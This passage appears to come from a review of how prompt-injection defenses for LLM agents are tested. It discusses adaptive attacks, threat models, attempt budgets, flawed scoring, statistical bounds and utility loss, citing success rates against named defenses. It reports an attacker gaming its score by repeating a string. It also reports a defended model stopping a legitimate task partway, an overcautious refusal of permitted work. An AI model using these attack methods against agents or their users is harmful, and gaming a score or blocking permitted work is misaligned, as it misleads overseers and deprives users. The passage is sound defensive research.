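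That was the right decision, because the reward stayed at zero for most of the combinations they tried, not just for RAISED. This suggests that the problem was in the search. An attack that gave partial credit, or that trained on an easier model alongside the defended one, as RL-Hammer does, might have made progress. RAISED's resistance to adaptive attacks is therefore unknown.

### Does the attack work without the defense?

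Testers should first run the same attack with the defense switched off. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the undefended Gemma model followed static injections in only 1.0% of cases, so a defense had little to prevent. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each tool result, lowered the rate to 0.0%. On AgentDojo, where attacks on the undefended model succeeded in 39.5% of cases, sandwiching lowered the rate only to 34.1%. A developer who had used InjecAgent alone could have reported that no attack succeeded against sandwiching.

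Success against an undefended model shows that an attack can work, but not that its search can adapt to a defense. Testers can check this by running the search against an older defense that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure against a new defense is little evidence that the new defense is robust.

### A stated attacker and a fitted attack

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, can see and can write. Without one, readers can't tell which attacks a claim covers. MELON, for example, was easier to beat when the attacker knew how it worked. Dhouib and colleagues explicitly define an attacker who controls the output of one or more tools, can't change the user's request, sees no gradients or probabilities, and doesn't tailor the text to the defended model.

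The attack must also fit the defense. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers who run an optimized attack usually apply a general method such as GCG unchanged. This can make a defense look stronger than it is. For example, the perplexity filter caught most of GCG's odd strings but almost none of Zhan and colleagues' more readable texts. Hand-designed attacks also exposed weak tests in the 2020 study of image defenses. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defense by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

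### Enough attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how many successful attacks a test can miss if it gives the attacker only a few rounds. They ran 945 matches in which one language model attacked another on one of 21 tasks. In one task, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker tries to get a weak paper in. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier texts and the replies, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The table shows the share of matches that the attacker had won by each round.

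| Defender | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

After one round, two of the three models appear perfectly robust. Attack success rates were still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computing time, so more rounds could push the rates above those in the last column. The models had no tools, and an attack counted as successful if it produced a forbidden output, such as a leaked password, so the rates may differ for agents that take actions.

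Testers should plot attack success against the number of attempts and continue until the curve levels off. Even then, a curve that is flat at zero can make a weak defense look robust. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against DataSentinel, the attacker's scores were uniformly low at first. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that worked. A curve that levels off after many successes is better evidence that the search has found most of what it can.

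Several different attackers can find more successful attacks than one attacker alone. In Jain and colleagues' study, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts against each defender as the best single model did, though they also used three times as many matches.

### What counts as a success

An attacker that optimizes a score may find a way to raise it without achieving the real goal. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, the score depended on how likely the model was to output a certain string, and the attacker could choose both the string and the text around it. The attacker learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The resulting high score was weak evidence that StruQ's model would obey an injected instruction.

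A scoring rule can also miss real successes. Some of Jain and colleagues' checks skip the text around a refusal, so that a model isn't penalized for explaining what it won't reveal. In one task, the secret was an email address whose domain contained a word the check treated as a sign of refusal, so the check could overlook a real leak. When they rescored the same 945 matches with a broader rule, successes rose from 108 to 152, though some of the additional cases only repeated text the attacker had supplied, which reveals nothing new. Leaving out approvals of code that might already have been repaired instead lowered the count from 108 to 97. The overall success rate for the same transcripts therefore ranges from 10% to 16%, depending on the rule. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives 8.3% to 19.0% for the three defenders after 15 rounds, slightly more than the table above. Both versions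 describe 945 matches, so a change in scoring probably explains the difference.

Technical failures can distort the count too. In a public competition that Jain and colleagues organized, the original records listed 4,277 wins for attackers. In 838 of these, or about a fifth, the defender's software had crashed, timed out or returned an error.

Some testers use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, mostly in jailbreak tests. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges are unreliable because adversarial text can fool them too. AgentDojo's automatic scoring, which uses ordinary code, also failed in some cases during the human competition, and people had to settle the appeals. Testers should read a sample of the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, because each success that the scoring misses makes the defense look better.

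### What zero successes can show

Suppose an attack fails in all 80 scenarios of a test. If its true success rate is p and the scenarios are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁸⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

If an attack never succeeds in a test of this size, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. At any higher rate, the test would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. To bring this bound below 1%, the test would need 299 scenarios, and the attack would have to fail in all of them.

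The real uncertainty is larger than this bound suggests. AgentDojo's scenarios combine a limited number of user tasks and malicious goals, so 80 of them provide less information than 80 unrelated cases. More importantly, the bound covers only the attack the testers ran. AgentDojo's best-known fixed attack text succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. Zero successes in 80 scenarios would put this text's success rate below about 3.7%, but Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded against the same model in 75% of scenarios.

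### How small chances add up

In the human competition, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON on one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, compared with 11.1% without it. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which is 33% for 100 attempts and 87% for 500.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. It could be higher because attackers learn from their failures. Jain and colleagues tested two attackers on three tasks, giving each 15 attempts per match. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies to them won 13 of 36 matches, and the one that could not won none. Independent attempts would not explain that difference.

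The figure could be lower if success rates differ widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Suppose an injection works 40% of the time on one agent in a hundred and never on the others. The average is again 0.4%, but an attacker who sends 100 attempts to one randomly chosen agent succeeds only about 1% of the time, because every attempt fails if the agent is one of the other 99.

The defender may also change between attempts. In another of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the attacker won 57.4% of matches when the defender could not see earlier rounds and 31.5% when it could. An assistant that receives separate calendar invitations from a stranger probably starts afresh with each one, unless it keeps a record of suspicious senders.

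### People, ordinary tasks and released code

Automated search can miss attacks that people find, as it did in the human competition. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers full details of the defense, and that academic researchers make their defenses easy for outsiders to try.

Testers also need to measure how much a defense reduces the agent's ability to do legitimate tasks. On Gemma, the detector PromptGuard 2 reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%, but utility during attacks fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. For a detector, counting false alarms would reveal part of this loss. A model trained to resist injections can fail less visibly, by stopping partway through a legitimate task. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user tells the agent to change a password by itself, which requires a verification code that the agent can look up with its tools.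 The original model looks up the code and finishes the task, but the trained model stops and asks the user for the code.

Some of the damage a defense does to a model appears only outside agent tasks. Dhouib and colleagues trained Nemotron, another open model, with an improved version of SecAlign. Doubling the length of training reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%. The model's scores on tool-use tests fell by about two points at most, but its score on a test of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. A developer who compared the two versions by attack success alone would have chosen the one trained for longer and missed the loss in programming ability.

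Released code and models let others check all of this. StruQ and SecAlign's developers had published their models, so Jia and colleagues could show that both defenses were weaker than reported. But Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of Nasr and colleagues' search before they could compare it with their own attack. Saved transcripts let researchers apply a new scoring rule without repeating the experiment, which is especially useful with commercial models because they can change after a test.

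### Objections to demanding tests

A successful white-box attack shows that some text gets past the defense, but not that an outsider could find it, since few outsiders have the model's weights. Many of the attacks that broke published defenses didn't need the weights, though. Choudhary and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search used only the system's responses and, when attacking detectors, the detectors' scores. Developers who consider white-box attackers unrealistic can test against strong black-box attackers instead, but they still have to show that the defense survives them.

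Some defenses have guarantees that hold however large the attacker's budget is. An attacker cannot add a step to a plan that CaMeL has already fixed, or use a minority of poisoned documents to win a vote that a certificate covers. These guarantees counter the complaint that testing with a huge budget is unfair because an unlimited budget can break anything. Many successful attacks also needed few resources, and the evolutionary search often took only a few dozen queries. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack requires, but only if that amount is beyond current technology.

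Static tests take few resources to run and give every defense the same inputs. They help reject weak defenses and check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. However, using the same inputs doesn't make a comparison fair, because a saved collection tends to make the model it was developed against look worse than the others. When Jain and colleagues replayed the texts from 62 successful matches, the texts succeeded again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% on the other two models. Texts that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while texts that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

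Results from adaptive tests are also hard to compare, because they depend on the attacker. Against the same three defenders, Opus won 16.8% of its matches and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. Testers can reduce this problem by running the same attackers with the same budget against every defense, then adding an attack designed for each defense. This need not take very long. The 945 matches took about 104 hours of running time, or under seven minutes each.

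A defense can also be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder without stopping all of them, because an attacker who has to send every attempt to a real victim may give up. The developer should then claim only that attacks are harder, and report how many attempts, how much time and how much money an attacker needs with and without the defense. It also matters whether the attacker has to repeat this effort for every victim.

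### Whether a defense can fail and how often it will

A single successful attack proves that a defense can fail. To find one, researchers can look wherever they expect a weakness and ignore failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues took a similar approach, choosing the attacks they thought most likely to beat each defense. Their success rates of over 90% refute claims of near-perfect robustness but don't measure the risk to a typical user.

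Estimating how often a defense will fail requires a different kind of test, in which researchers choose tasks that represent real use before they see any results, count every attempt, and give the attacker a realistic budget and level of knowledge. The choice of tasks can change the estimate a great deal. Opus lost 7.9% of its matches overall, but in a follow-up where Opus was also the attacker, the defending Opus lost 38 of 60 on a task that required protecting another user's password. On the conference task, where the attacker could add forged review scores, Opus lost none of 60 and Gemini lost 47. The overall average would mislead both a company that runs a coding assistant and a conference that uses a model to screen papers.

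Even an accurate estimate for the right tasks would give only the chance that an attack succeeds. The number of people harmed also depends on how many attackers try and how many users each can reach, and none of these benchmarks measure either factor.
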